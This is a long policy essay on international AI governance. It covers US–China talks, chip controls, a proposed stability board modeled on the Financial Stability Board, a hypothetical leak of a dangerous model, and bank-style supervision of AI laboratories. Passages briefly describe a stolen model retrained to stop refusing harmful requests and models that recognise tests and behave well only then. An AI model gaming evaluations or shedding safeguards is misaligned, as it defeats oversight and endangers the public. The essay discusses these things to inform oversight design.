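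MacCarthy and Schonander consider both ideas premature. They accept that red lines might come up once the two sides have built some trust, but they also say the two sides should not aim for shared norms. It is hard to see how an exchange that avoids even norms would lead to limits. Time is also a problem, because the United States and the Soviet Union took nine years to get from a hotline to limits on missiles, and AI will have changed greatly in nine years.

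Arms control also raises the difficulty of deciding what would be fair. American companies control roughly 70 percent of the world's AI computing power and Chinese companies about 10 percent, according to an essay in Foreign Affairs. If both countries froze their computing power at today's level, China would be locked into a seven-to-one disadvantage. If each accepted a cap of 40 percent of today's world total, American companies would have to switch off three-sevenths of their chips while Chinese companies could quadruple theirs.

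China already makes this kind of argument about nuclear weapons. Renshaw and Hunnicutt (2026) explain in *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* that China has long resisted formal talks, saying its arsenal is much smaller than those of the United States and Russia. The three leaders met in Shenzhen on the same day as the talks on AI and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, but set no date. McGuire's proposal would probably meet the same resistance. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University has insisted on reciprocity and said China would not accept a framework defined by the United States alone.

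A rule for individual training runs would be easier to negotiate than a cap on total computing power, because China would not have to accept permanent inferiority and the United States would not have to switch anything off. Each government could promise to notify the other before any run above a certain size and to describe the safety tests it would require. Satellites and power records are also most likely to reveal the largest runs. Each side would know more about how fast the other was moving, though the rule would not stop the race.

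### Chip controls as leverage and as a grievance

The United States restricts the sale of its best AI chips to China. The most advanced chip that Chinese buyers can get with a licence is Nvidia's H200, which Bessent called the company's second-tier chip. On November 16, 2026, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened the rules again, with effect from the day of the meeting. The new rule also restricts Chinese access to advanced chips in overseas data centres that rent out computing power, AsiaOne reported. That deals with the Malaysian problem described above, but only for Chinese companies and on terms set by the United States.

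According to the essay in Foreign Affairs, computing power is the most significant American advantage over China because it lets American companies train larger and more capable models. Washington could therefore offer China access to better chips in exchange for limits on Chinese models.

But nobody in the American debate seems to want to offer China looser chip controls. McGuire and Bessent favour strict controls, and McGuire, like MacCarthy and Schonander, would keep them out of the safety talks. Controls that are not up for negotiation can slow China down, but they can't be traded for a concession. Keeping the subjects apart makes sense for incident warnings, because a government should not have to settle a dispute over chips before it reports an escaped AI agent. It makes much less sense for verified limits on computing power, which are themselves agreements about chips.

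The two subjects are already hard to separate in practice. China's Commerce Ministry placed the first AI session within the trade consultations, where the two sides bargain. The United States has started to control models as well as chips. In June it ordered Anthropic to restrict foreign access to Mythos and its sister model Fable, and it later lifted the restrictions on Fable but not on Mythos. According to Quartz (2026), Chinese authorities were discussing curbs on overseas access to their own best models. Both governments are moving towards limits on the spread of powerful systems, as Bremmer and Suleyman wanted, but each is doing so partly to keep its systems from the other.

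Chip controls have not ended the talks so far. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, described new friction over chips but also a warm meeting, and both leaders spoke in favour of cooperation on AI safety on the day the rule took effect. The controls may instead harm the talks gradually. Bessent said Chinese companies were ordering few H200s because they were trying to develop their own chips, although he thought they were many years behind. As they catch up, Washington will have less to offer, and verification will become harder because chips made and used inside China leave no sales records abroad.

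But the new rule gives cloud companies a strong reason to find out who is renting their chips. Inspectors would need the same information to enforce an agreement, so a future treaty could build on those records if they also had to include American customers. Congress may tighten the controls further. In July, MacCarthy and Schonander noted that some members wanted tough new limits on sales to China and on who can use American technology in foreign data centres.

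### The next step

The two governments are in regular contact, the first step in the table, and have agreed to take the second. They have also made two declarations about human control, although only the one on nuclear weapons clearly has the support of both. Trump and Xi are next due to meet in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

The incident channel will be more useful once both governments name the offices that will answer it and publish the same definition of an incident. A drill would be better evidence that it works, and a real warning that arrived before the press reported the incident would be better still. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that without agencies able to test models, set thresholds and follow up, leaders will have created "a channel rather than a process". Evidence that the exchange of testing methods works would be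 American and Chinese specialists running the same test on the same model, perhaps one that anyone can download, and comparing results.

A real limit on military AI would need a single text, in English and Chinese, that states which decisions require a human. Verified limits are much further off. A small first step could be for each government to give the other a list of its largest data centres, which the recipient could check against its own satellite pictures.

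## Building the stability board

A dangerous AI model that anyone can download threatens every government, but an incident channel between Washington and Beijing would warn only two. Bremmer and Suleyman assigned such emergencies to the Geotechnology Stability Board, which they patterned on the Financial Stability Board (FSB). The FSB has coordinated its members for 17 years without the power to give them orders. The new board would need that power, at least in a crisis.

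### How the Financial Stability Board works

The G20 countries founded the FSB at their London summit in April 2009. It replaced the Financial Stability Forum, which the G7 had set up ten years earlier, and it admitted large emerging economies that the Forum had left out, such as China, India and Brazil.

According to an FSB (2026) press release, the FSB has members from 24 countries and jurisdictions and several international bodies, and about 70 other jurisdictions take part through six regional groups. The largest economies have three seats each, usually for the finance ministry, the central bank and a market regulator. Members decide by consensus, and a secretariat in Basel supports them.

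When FSB members find a weakness that could spread through the financial system, they agree on what regulators should do and often ask a specialist body to write a standard. Each government then decides whether to put the standard into its own law. Later, experts from other member countries review what each government has done, and the FSB reports the results to the G20.

The FSB published its recommendations for regulating crypto-assets in July 2023. More than two years later, an FSB (2025) review still found significant gaps and inconsistencies in how countries had carried them out. The FSB could publish that finding but couldn't make anyone act on it. It also can't enforce the recommendations in its reviews of individual countries. For example, it advised Spain to create a single national channel for reporting incidents, but the Spanish authorities decide whether to do so.

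The FSB's charter creates no legal rights or obligations. Members promise to adopt international standards and accept peer reviews, but the FSB can't fine a country, inspect a bank or close one. Countries mostly cooperate because foreign investors and regulators might otherwise distrust their banks. This pressure can get banks to raise their capital over several years, but a model that is already spreading would have to be contained much sooner.

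### What the new board would do

In *The AI power paradox*, Bremmer and Suleyman gave the board five main duties, most of which have some equivalent at the FSB.

| Duty of the new board | Nearest equivalent at the FSB | What would be new |
|---|---|---|
| Pool expertise and resources | Members assess weaknesses together | A need for AI engineers as well as economists |
| Prevent and respond to crises | Regulators plan together for the failure of a large bank | Crises outside finance |
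| Stop companies from shopping for lax jurisdictions | Common standards and peer reviews | Action against firms that hide behind where they are registered |
| Keep a direct line to the largest technology companies | The FSB consults banks, but national authorities supervise them | An international body that deals with the firms itself |
| Remove a dangerous open-weight model | None | Power to take it down or direct national authorities to do so |

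The direct line to the companies could save hours in a crisis, but it would also give them a way to influence the board. It is harder to stop companies from choosing countries with lax rules, because a developer can register in a country that has no AI law and rent computers in another. The board could have its members apply the rules wherever a company runs its models or has customers, but they would have to agree to this in advance.

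The power to remove a model goes well beyond the FSB's powers. Even when a giant bank is failing, its home government decides what happens. Swiss authorities had spent years planning with American and British regulators for the possible failure of Credit Suisse. When the bank was about to collapse in March 2023, they set that plan aside and arranged for its rival UBS to buy it, and the FSB had no authority to order otherwise.

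Bremmer and Suleyman wanted the board to have "the clear authority" and the ability to remove a model. They based its authority on "government support" without naming a legal instrument. One precedent is the UN Security Council's sanctions lists. A committee names a person, and every UN member must freeze that person's assets under its own law. But in 2008 the EU's highest court struck down the freeze on a Saudi businessman, Yassin Kadi, because he had no fair chance to contest the evidence. A developer whose model the board had removed could make the same complaint. Either the United States or China could also veto any Security Council resolution that created a power to remove models.

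More realistically, each member could pass a law that lets its own regulator act on the board's warning within hours, with a court reviewing the decision afterwards. This wouldn't need a treaty, but it would cover only the countries that passed the law. It is less clear how the board could use its own "ability" to remove a model, since it would have no control over other people's servers unless it hacked them. In practice, it would have to work through national authorities.

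### Earlier proposals on the same model

The FSB had inspired proposals for governing technology before 2023. Robert Fay, a former Bank of Canada official, proposed a Digital Stability Board in 2019 while at the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian research institute. It would have coordinated rules and standards for the big digital platforms, watched for new risks and advised countries on good practice. In 2020 Rohinton Medhora, then CIGI's president, and Taylor Owen of McGill University included the idea in their call for a "digital Bretton Woods", named after the 1944 conference that created the IMF and the World Bank.

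Governments never created that board. Its design was closer to the FSB than Bremmer and Suleyman's is, because it was meant mainly for slow problems such as how platforms use personal data. A body that works by consensus and persuasion is reasonably well suited to those. Bremmer and Suleyman kept the model but added emergencies, for which it is much less suitable.

### A dangerous model on the loose

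A hypothetical case illustrates a problem the board would face. At 2 a.m. on a Saturday, an anonymous account posts a stolen model on an American website where developers share their work. The model has a trillion parameters, the numbers it learned in training. At half a byte each, they fill 500 gigabytes. Downloading them over a fast connection of one gigabit per second takes about 67 minutes, so the first complete copies exist soon after 3 a.m.

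In a hypothetical case, a researcher in London finds that a stolen AI model will guide an untrained person through making a dangerous virus. She emails the website hosting it and the UK's AI Security Institute, but neither has a duty to tell other governments. The company that developed the model may not know about the theft yet, and the EU's code of practice would give it up to five days after finding out to report it.

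By 7 a.m. the website has removed the model, but two hundred people have already downloaded it. The website needs no government order, since its terms of service let it remove what it likes. The company could also have sent a copyright notice, although it is unclear whether copyright covers a model's parameters. If the company had released the model itself under an open licence, it would have had no such claim.

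At 10 a.m. one of them shares it through BitTorrent, which sends files directly between users, so there is no central server to shut down. Another posts it on a Chinese website. Chinese regulators can order the site to delete it, but only after someone tells them about it. Officials in Washington might do so through the new US–China incident channel, if they have heard about the model and decide that it counts as an incident.

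By 4 p.m. a user has trained the model to stop refusing harmful requests and posted the result under another name. Websites can recognize an exact copy of a file by its digital fingerprint, but changing even one parameter changes the fingerprint. Comparing two models' parameters can often show that they are related, but someone has to find the new file and check it.

On Sunday, government lawyers look for a law that applies. The European Commission can require a provider to withdraw a model from the market, but the thief is anonymous. EU law also requires websites to act on illegal content once they know about it, but a file of parameters is illegal only if some other law makes it so. In the United States, federal courts ruled around 2000 that the First Amendment protects computer source code as speech. A website that refused to delete the model could argue that parameters are protected too.

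#### What faster action could achieve

A board could have made the most difference in the first few hours. The researcher would have had one number to call, and staff there could have warned every large website and every member government at once. The board's chance of containing the model would have fallen quickly as more people downloaded it. If each person who downloads the model has a 2 percent chance of posting it again, the chance that at least one of them does so is 33 percent after 20 downloads and 98 percent after 200.

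But the first downloads finish in little more than an hour, and in this case nobody noticed the danger for three hours. Requiring websites to hold very large models from unknown accounts for two days before publishing them would probably do more good than the fastest removal. The delay would also annoy honest developers, so the rule would have to apply only to models above a high capability threshold.

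Past removals have not kept models offline. After Llama-1 leaked in 2023, Meta used copyright notices to get copies taken off websites, but the model remained available through BitTorrent. In August 2024 the company Runway deleted its page for Stable Diffusion 1.5, a popular image generator, and users soon posted copies on the same website. But governments regarded neither model as an emergency, so these cases don't show what a determined effort by many countries could achieve.

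Removal is still useful after copies have spread. Most people would no longer find the model through an ordinary search. At 500 gigabytes, the model would fill most of the memory of eight 80-gigabyte data-centre chips. Few people own such machines, so most would have to rent them, and cloud companies could refuse to run the model if they checked customers' activity. Slowing the model's spread and use would also give companies that sell synthetic DNA time to tighten their checks on orders. None of this would stop a government or a well-funded group with its own chips, and it would help less as people produced smaller versions of the model.

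Chatham House recommends building "kill switches" into AI systems so that developers can shut them down in a crisis. These can work for a model that runs on the developer's own computers, but people who have downloaded a model can delete the switch. Chatham House's other suggestions are better suited to downloaded models. Governments would pass emergency powers in advance, define what triggers them and put them under court supervision. Technical experts from allied countries would form rapid-response teams, probably within the existing network of national AI safety institutes. The allies would need help from a team outside the alliance to deal with the Chinese website.

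The board could also act when it shouldn't. Bremmer and Suleyman accepted that "some level of online censorship will be necessary", and a government might try to use the board against a model that merely embarrassed it. Emergency orders should therefore expire after a few days unless a court confirms them, and the board should publish its reasons once it is safe to do so. Outsiders could then judge the board by how many hours passed between the first warning and the removal, how often members ignored its orders and how often courts overturned them.

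### What the FSB has done about AI

The FSB has begun to deal with AI, mostly as something banks use. In June 2026 it proposed 12 "sound practices" for financial institutions, which the law-firm blog Regulation Tomorrow summarized. Under these practices, for example, a bank's directors should decide how much AI risk to take, and its staff should check the data behind each system and keep people in charge of important uses. The FSB has since finalized the practices. They may make banks safer, but they place no duties on the companies that build the models.

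Andrew Bailey, chair of the FSB and Governor of the Bank of England, went further in a letter to G20 finance ministers and central bank governors, published on August 31. Bailey (2026) warned that frontier AI may change "the speed, scale and economics of cyber risk" and so undermine confidence across the financial system. He asked authorities to support the safe and responsible release of models around the world. He also stressed banks' ability to recover from an attack and the resilience of the technology companies they all depend on.

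The letter is close to technoprudentialism in spirit, because Bailey treats the release of an AI model as a possible threat to a whole system, well before any bank is in trouble. But he could only ask, because finance ministers and central bankers don't usually decide which models a company may release. The FSB said only that it was looking at what steps it could take "within its mandate and expertise".

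Chatham House suggests extending the FSB's existing crisis coordination arrangements to financial shocks caused by AI. This would be quick because the members wouldn't have to negotiate a treaty or found a new organization. Regulators from different countries already meet in crisis management groups to plan for the failure of each of the largest banks, as they did for Credit Suisse. In 2025 the FSB also finished a common format for reporting cyberattacks and other operational failures, so banks don't have to describe the same incident differently to every regulator. Adding a few questions about the AI model involved would take little work.

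These arrangements would help most if, for example, AI agents attacked payment systems in several countries at the same time. Central banks could share information, agree on whether to keep markets open and lend to banks that ran short of cash. But nobody involved would have authority over the company whose model was carrying out the attack. The FSB could therefore take on part of the new board's job right away, but only the financial part. For crises outside finance, Chatham House proposes that the UN's technology office write its own procedures for AI incidents that cross borders.

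### The cryptography disclosures of December 2026

Three months after Bailey's letter, AI did shake confidence in financial markets, though not through an attack. On December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Cryptography scrambles data so that only the intended recipient can read it, and proves that a message or payment is genuine. In the joint statement, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public. They did not name the algorithms or publish their methods. The findings do not affect the newer US standards for post-quantum cryptography, which are designed to withstand quantum computers.

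#### Who knew, and when

The companies said they had reported the weaknesses "promptly" to the US government, but they withheld the exact dates of discovery. The best clue to the timing is a Reuters report, published in The Jerusalem Post as *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*. Unnamed sources told Reuters that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had paused AI research on cryptography at the request of the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones. One source said Anthropic's work had been on hold since October, and Google's stopped in November. The NSA therefore probably knew about at least some of the findings by October, although it might have asked for a pause before it saw them. The agency has since pushed back against such reports (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*).

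Britain learned of the discovery from the United States. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre heard about it through classified channels, according to *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026). The centre's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, called the discovery new and valid but did not say when the message had arrived. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) notes that another company, Cloudflare, which handles traffic for millions of websites, had also been briefed, according to its chief executive. It is not clear whether Washington told other governments.

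The public learned on December 2 that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting cryptography in current use. The NSA and two other American agencies announced the disclosures but said there was no "immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin 2026, *Feds*). The same day, the NSA urged operators of the most sensitive government networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography. Eight technology companies endorsed the advice.

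These messages were hard to reconcile, and other news added to the confusion. Two days earlier Anthropic had published a separate, theoretical attack on the mathematics behind the post-quantum standards. On December 3 Geller (2026), in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, reported that experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption. Others guessed which algorithms were weak. Bitcoin, which relies on cryptography, fell sharply. According to Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026), in *The world is not ending*, the joint statement on December 5 was partly meant to calm people.

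Anthropic had been more open when less was at stake. In July, *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described attacks on a proposed signature scheme and on a weakened version of a common cipher, neither of which affected systems in use. Anthropic showed the theoretical attack to a group of outside cryptographers and to the US government before publishing it in November. For the weaknesses in live systems, the companies consulted the government closely on what to disclose and when. This seems sensible, but it means the most serious findings get the least outside scrutiny.

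#### What a board would have changed

A board would have had no model to remove, because the companies found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models, but it could have helped with the timetable. The US government's plan, set in June, gives its agencies until 2030 or 2031 to protect their most important systems and until 2035 to finish. Britain kept its own goal of 2030 for the highest-priority systems. NIST, the American standards agency, promised a faster schedule without giving dates, while Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish in the first half of 2027. A bank with branches in several countries needs to know which timetable to follow. Agreeing on one and announcing it everywhere on the same day is the kind of work the FSB does well.

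Financial authorities were already acting, at least in Britain. Clancy's *Bank of England warns UK firms to act now on quantum security* (2026), published two days before the American warning, reported that the Bank had stressed the need for speed at an industry roundtable. On December 2 the Bank pressed lenders to move to post-quantum cryptography as soon as possible, according to PYMNTS's *Bank of England Presses Lenders to Adopt Post-Quantum Cryptography Fast* (2026). Business Quarter's *Regulators urge banks to prepare for encryption risks* (2026) reported that British regulators also urged banks and insurers to make contingency plans but did not change their deadlines. Other countries' central banks would have benefited from the same head start. If Bailey's staff knew about the discovery in advance, they may not have been free to share it with the rest of the FSB.

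The case for secrecy was strong. A board with the FSB's membership would include China and Russia, and a detailed warning could have shown their intelligence agencies how to read other countries' messages. Friendly governments leak too. If each of 24 members had a 3 percent chance of leaking the secret before the announcement, the chance of at least one leak would be about 52 percent, compared with 14 percent for a group of five close allies. No American government would have accepted the larger risk, and Sam Altman of OpenAI said it was right for the government to decide "who sees what when".

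But the government that made this decision also stood to gain from the weaknesses, because the NSA could use them to spy on others for as long as they stayed secret. Soghoian argued that NIST should speak for the government instead. The Reuters sources said the NSA was considering a rule that would give it the first look at any significant findings. A board without an intelligence service would have been a more neutral place to report weaknesses, but the United States would probably not let its companies report there first.

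The reported pause is the closest anyone has come to using the board's emergency power. If the sources are right, one agency got three of the world's leading AI developers to stop a line of research without going to court, issuing a public order or publishing a reason. It could do so because all three are American. A Chinese laboratory working on the same problem would have had no reason to stop. Anthropic and OpenAI cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's warning that slowing legitimate research won't prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries.

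A workable board would probably have to share instructions more widely than technical details. The government that received the original report would keep those details within a small group. The board would tell every member which systems to replace first and by when, and it would give central banks a few days' notice to prepare for trouble in the markets. Even a list of systems to replace would give a skilled attacker a hint. In December, the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda used the NSA's guidance to infer that the hidden discovery might concern a widely used type of encryption. The notice would therefore have to be short, and members would need to have rehearsed their response.

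## Supervising AI firms as banks are supervised

The FSB deals mainly with governments, while national supervisors do most of the work of preventing one bank's failure from causing others. They identify the banks whose failure would do the most damage and make them hold more capital. If AI resembles finance as closely as Bremmer and Suleyman suggest, a supervisor should be able to treat an AI developer the same way.

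### How a bank becomes systemically important

The FSB named the first group of global systemically important banks in November 2011, according to its *2025 list of global systemically important banks* (2025). The method for choosing them comes from the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a group of central banks and bank supervisors that sets international standards. The method measures how much a bank's failure would harm the world economy and ignores how likely the bank is to fail, so a huge bank qualifies even if it is well run.

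Under the rules in the Basel Committee's *Global systemically important banks*, supervisors compare each bank with a sample built around the world's 75 largest. They calculate the bank's share of the sample's total in each of five equally weighted categories, and each percentage point counts as 100 points. For example, a bank with a 3% share in one category would score 300 points there.

| Category | What supervisors measure | Share of the sample | Points |
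|---|---|---|---|
| Size | Total exposures, such as loans and securities | 2% | 200 |
| Cross-border activity | Claims and debts outside the home country | 3% | 300 |
| Interconnectedness | Dealings with other financial firms, securities issued | 1% | 100 |
| Substitutability | Payments, safekeeping of assets, underwriting, trading | 2.5% | 250 |
| Complexity | Derivatives, hard-to-value assets, securities for trading or sale | 1.5% | 150 |
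| Average | | 2% | 200 |

The current thresholds are in the Basel Committee's *Global systemically important banks (G-SIB)*. A bank with 130 points or more is systemically important, and the Committee sorts such banks into buckets 100 points wide. A score of 200 puts the invented bank in the lowest bucket, which runs from 130 to 229. It must hold extra capital worth 1 percent of its risk-weighted assets, a total that counts risky loans more heavily than safe ones. If those assets are $800 billion, the bank needs another $8 billion of its owners' money. At 230 points, the surcharge would rise to 1.5 percent, or $12 billion. To fall below 130 points, the bank would have to cut its average share by more than a third.

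Designated banks also face stricter rules on loss-absorbing debt, planning for their own failure, and supervision (ABA Banking Journal, 2024). The November 2026 list has 29 banks, 16 of them in the lowest bucket, according to Yicai Global's *FSB Keeps China's Five Large State-Owned Banks in Same Buckets* (2026). JPMorgan Chase is the only bank in the fourth bucket. The fifth, which carries a 3.5 percent surcharge, is empty. The Committee hopes the prospect of this surcharge will discourage the biggest banks from becoming more systemically important.

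Supervisors can override the formula in rare cases, if they document their reasons. A supervisor needs a stronger case to lower the requirement for a bank from its own country than to raise it, and the reverse is true for foreign supervisors. An AI regime would need a similar safeguard, since governments would want to protect their own developers.

The score measures each bank relative to the others, so it does not show whether the whole system has become riskier. The sample's total exposures grew from €66 trillion at the end of 2013 to €112 trillion at the end of 2024. A bank that grew by 69 percent over those years would have kept the same size score.

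American supervisors also use a second formula, whose fixed denominators make surcharges rise as banks grow. *The 2026 GSIB Surcharge Proposal* (2026), from the Financial Services Forum, which lobbies for the largest American banks, argues that this penalizes economic growth rather than risk. The Federal Reserve has proposed adjusting the formula every year for growth and inflation. That is reasonable if a bank's danger depends on its size relative to the economy. A similar adjustment would be much harder to defend for AI, because a model's danger depends on what it can do, even if its rivals can do the same.

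### Scoring an AI developer

A supervisor who tried to fill in the same table for an AI company would soon run out of numbers.

| Bank category | Nearest equivalent for an AI developer | What exists |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Computing power, users, revenue | Outside estimates and some company figures; the EU's threshold for training computation |
| Cross-border activity | Customers and data centres abroad | Company records, with no common public format |
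| Interconnectedness | Models, data, suppliers and tools shared with other developers | No established measure |
| Substitutability | Hospitals, banks and agencies that could not quickly switch to a rival | No established measure |
| Complexity | How freely a company's agents act and how many systems they can change | Tests of single models, nothing for a whole company |

The bank formula would need changes even if the figures were perfect. Suppose a developer controls 30 percent of its industry's computing power and scores zero in every other category. Its average is 6 percent, or 600 points, which would put it in the empty top bucket. The average score in a sample of 75 banks is about 133, so the cutoff of 130 selects banks with roughly average scores or higher. In a sample of ten AI developers, the average would be 1,000, and nearly all of them would exceed the cutoff. A supervisor could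 raise the cutoff but would have no history of failures on which to base the new one.

It is also unclear what the score should predict. A bank fails when it can't pay its debts. An AI developer could fail by going bankrupt and leaving its customers without a service, by losing a model to thieves, or by deploying a model that attacks other people's computers. If a company has a billion users who mostly write emails, its bankruptcy would do great harm, but the other failures might do little. The reverse would be true of a laboratory with 200 customers and a model that can help design a pathogen. Market share is therefore a better guide to the damage from an outage than to the damage from misuse. For misuse, the EU's approach of classifying models by how powerful they are makes more sense.

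After the 2008 crisis, the United States gave a council of regulators the power to place companies that aren't banks under the Federal Reserve's supervision. The council chose the insurers AIG, Prudential and MetLife and the lender GE Capital. MetLife sued and won in 2016, and by the end of 2018 the council had released the other three. A law that gave regulators this power over AI developers would need much more exact criteria, because a developer they chose would probably sue as well.

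### Mehta's early-warning system

Pranav Mehta's *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, published in July 2026, is the most detailed attempt so far to adapt bank rules to AI. It proposes a system for governing the models that laboratories use internally. These are often the most capable versions, and companies may use them for months before the public sees them. They are also among the least governed, because most regulation starts when a product goes on the market.

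The system has two layers, reporting and safety buffers. Laboratory staff, hired testers, independent researchers or government evaluators would report to a government coordinator on dangerous abilities, signs that a model was escaping control, security breaches such as theft, and hidden flaws in a model's goals. In the American version, the Commerce Department's export-control bureau would receive the reports, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's AI testing office, would assess them.

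The coordinator would pass each report to a group of specialists in cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, loss of control, or model theft and sabotage. Each group would prepare emergency plans in advance, such as cutting a model off from the network, and could take the worst cases to the White House's National Security Council. The groups would be independent of the laboratories, although company engineers could join in rotation and would withdraw from cases involving their employer. This arrangement would have helped with the stolen model in the earlier example, when nobody knew whom to call.

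#### Three measures of risk

The buffers depend on three numbers. *Effective Compute-at-Risk* estimates how much damage a misbehaving model could do:

Effective Compute-at-Risk = training compute × autonomy × reach

Autonomy runs from 0 for a model that can't act on its own to 1 for the most autonomous system anyone has built. Reach also runs from 0 to 1, with the most widely deployed model at 1. A powerful model in a sealed test environment would otherwise score close to zero, so Mehta sets a minimum reach for any model above a certain capability.

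The next number, *Cumulative Red-Team Hours*, measures how long experts have spent trying to make the model misbehave. Each hour is weighted for the testers' independence and for their access to the model. The *Alignment Robustness Score*, from 0 to 1, measures how consistently the model behaves safely under attack, in unfamiliar situations and on long tasks.

A laboratory with a high first number or low scores on the others would face stricter controls, much as a bank with riskier loans must hold more capital. Mehta would also designate "Systemically Important AI Institutions", whose buffers would grow with the whole company's footprint.

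#### Model X

In the appendix, Mehta works through an invented case. Model X, which took 3 × 10^26 operations to train, is used as an assistant by about 400 researchers at a designated laboratory. Mehta rates its autonomy at 0.70, with a plausible range of 0.55 to 0.85, because it has many tools and a lasting memory but can't release code by itself. Mehta rates its reach at 0.15 (range 0.10 to 0.25) because few people use it, but it can write to a software pipeline that feeds the company's products.

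The system multiplies the top values of the ranges, so that secrecy counts against a company. That gives 3 × 10^26 × 0.85 × 0.25, or about 6.4 × 10^25, which puts Model X above the 5 × 10^25 at which the strictest tier begins. Multiplying the central estimates would give 3.15 × 10^25, below that threshold.

Mehta attributes this to the laboratory's failure to disclose all of the model's tools, which widened the range for autonomy, but the calculation suggests that the uncertainty about reach matters more. If the company disclosed everything and proved that autonomy was exactly 0.70, the result would be 5.25 × 10^25, still in the strictest tier. If it proved that reach was exactly 0.15 and left autonomy uncertain, the result would be 3.8 × 10^25, and the model would no longer be in that tier. A company would therefore have the strongest reason to establish which other systems the model can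 reach, which is also useful for a supervisor to know.

The testing record looks better than it is.

| Testers | Hours | Independence | Access | Weighted hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The laboratory's own staff | 1,200 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 360 |
| Outside contractors who can retrain the model | 400 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 196 |
| A national AI safety institute with limited access | 80 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 32 |
| Total | 1,680 | | | 588 |

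The strictest tier requires 1,000 weighted hours, so Model X is 412 short. Its robustness score of 0.62 also falls below the required 0.75, because it behaves less safely on long tasks. The laboratory would have to cut off the model's access to most outside networks and to the software pipeline, stop adding users and tools, and pay for an independent evaluation.

The weights leave a loophole because a laboratory can add unlimited hours from its own staff, though each counts for only 0.3. Another 1,373 of these hours would make up the shortfall, and a team of ten could work them in less than four weeks without any outsider seeing the model. Mehta would discount repetitive tests, which helps, but a separate minimum for independent hours would close the loophole more reliably.

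The robustness score has a harder problem because some models can tell when they are being tested, as the UN panel found. A model that behaves well only during tests would get an excellent score.

#### Links between laboratories

A supervisor could calculate all three numbers for one model at a time, so none of this is macroprudential yet. Mehta's coordinator would also track what the laboratories have in common: base models, training data, cloud providers, safety tests, software for running agents, outside tools, and staff who move between companies. It would raise an alarm if the same trick for bypassing safeguards worked at two or more laboratories within a set period, or if several laboratories crossed a danger threshold at about the same time, patterns that no single company could see in its own records.

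*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) gives some theoretical support for worrying about shared weaknesses. It models a financial system in which many firms depend on similar AI agents. A bad software update hits all of them at once, and a larger fleet is more attractive to attackers. Each firm invests too little in prevention because much of the benefit would go to others, which is the usual argument for macroprudential rules. But the model also implies that monitoring can't remove the shared risk, and that only changing the system's structure beforehand can reduce it. If that holds for AI laboratories, reporting a shared flaw would not be enough, and Mehta's coordinator would need the power to make the laboratories less alike, for instance by requiring a backup from a different supplier.

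The design also borrows the countercyclical buffer, the extra capital that banks build up in good years. A Capability Surge Index would track how fast the designated laboratories' combined Compute-at-Risk was growing, and the coordinator would have to explain publicly whether it was tightening the controls. Compute-at-Risk has the same weakness as the bank score, because its autonomy ratings are relative to the leader. If three laboratories had models rated 1, 0.8 and 0.6, and all three doubled the time their agents could work unsupervised, the ratings would not change. Mehta adds two other inputs to the index, danger thresholds and progress on standard tests of agents, and the index would probably have to rely mostly on these.

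Nobody has tried the proposal, and the paper contains no experiments. Its weights and thresholds are placeholders for a voluntary pilot to adjust. Mehta admits that nobody yet measures the links between laboratories, and that bank supervisors needed decades of reporting before they could make comparable measurements. The two proposed host agencies have no power to demand incident reports. Mehta also lists ways the system could go wrong. One that designers of regulators seldom mention is that a government could use its coordinator to pressure companies or spy on them. The suggested protections are limits on the government's use of the data, court review, and an expiry date unless legislators renew the system.

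### Where the comparison breaks down

Mehta acknowledges that the analogy is limited because AI has no balance sheet. A bank's assets must equal its debts plus its owners' capital, so a false entry usually leaves a mismatch somewhere, and an auditor can ask the borrower whether a loan exists. An inspector can check an AI company's claim about training computation against its chips and electricity bills, but no similar equation links that computation to what the model can do.

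A more basic difference is that bank capital absorbs losses whatever their cause. A bank with $8 billion of extra capital can lose $8 billion more before it fails, whether the loss comes from mortgages, fraud or a war that no supervisor imagined. Red-team hours only make some accidents less likely, provided the testers looked for the right flaw, so an AI buffer fails against the surprises for which bank capital is most useful. The closest equivalent to capital would be money set aside to compensate victims, which could cover the damage from a bad cyberattack but hardly from a pandemic.

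Investors also help to supervise banks by selling shares and charging more for loans when they think a bank is in trouble, often before the regulator acts. AI has no equivalent, because even a listed developer's share price mainly reflects expected profits, which a reckless release may raise. Compulsory liability insurance could put a rough price on the risk, but insurers would have almost no past claims to base it on.

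Bank supervision is slow, too. The November 2026 list relies on figures from the end of 2025, and the new surcharges apply from January 2028. The Basel Committee reviews its method every three years. At the pace the UN panel cited, AI agents would be able to complete tasks several times longer after just the 11 months between the data and the list. Mehta would measure over periods of weeks to a few quarters and let a failed danger test trigger controls immediately, which leaves less time to find out whether the test was wrong.

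The last gap, the lack of an equivalent to emergency lending, is the hardest to fill. When a sound bank runs short of cash, the central bank can lend to it, and confidence that it will can prevent a panic. No institution can contain a spreading model or a released virus by lending money. Money does eventually repair much of the damage from a financial crisis, but it can't reverse deaths from an AI disaster or recall a published model.

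### Whether finance stands above geopolitics

Eurasia Group claims that macroprudential governance operates largely above geopolitics. This claim is about institutions and is easier to test, and the record since 2008 only partly supports it.

Before the FSB existed, even friendly governments protected themselves first. In September 2008 Ireland guaranteed the deposits in its own banks, which encouraged British savers to move their money there. A week later Britain used an anti-terrorism law to freeze the British assets of Landsbanki, a failing bank from Iceland, a NATO ally. G20 leaders didn't meet until that November, and founded the FSB the following April. Politics also shaped the rescue. During the crisis the Federal Reserve offered dollars to 14 foreign central banks, but not to China's.

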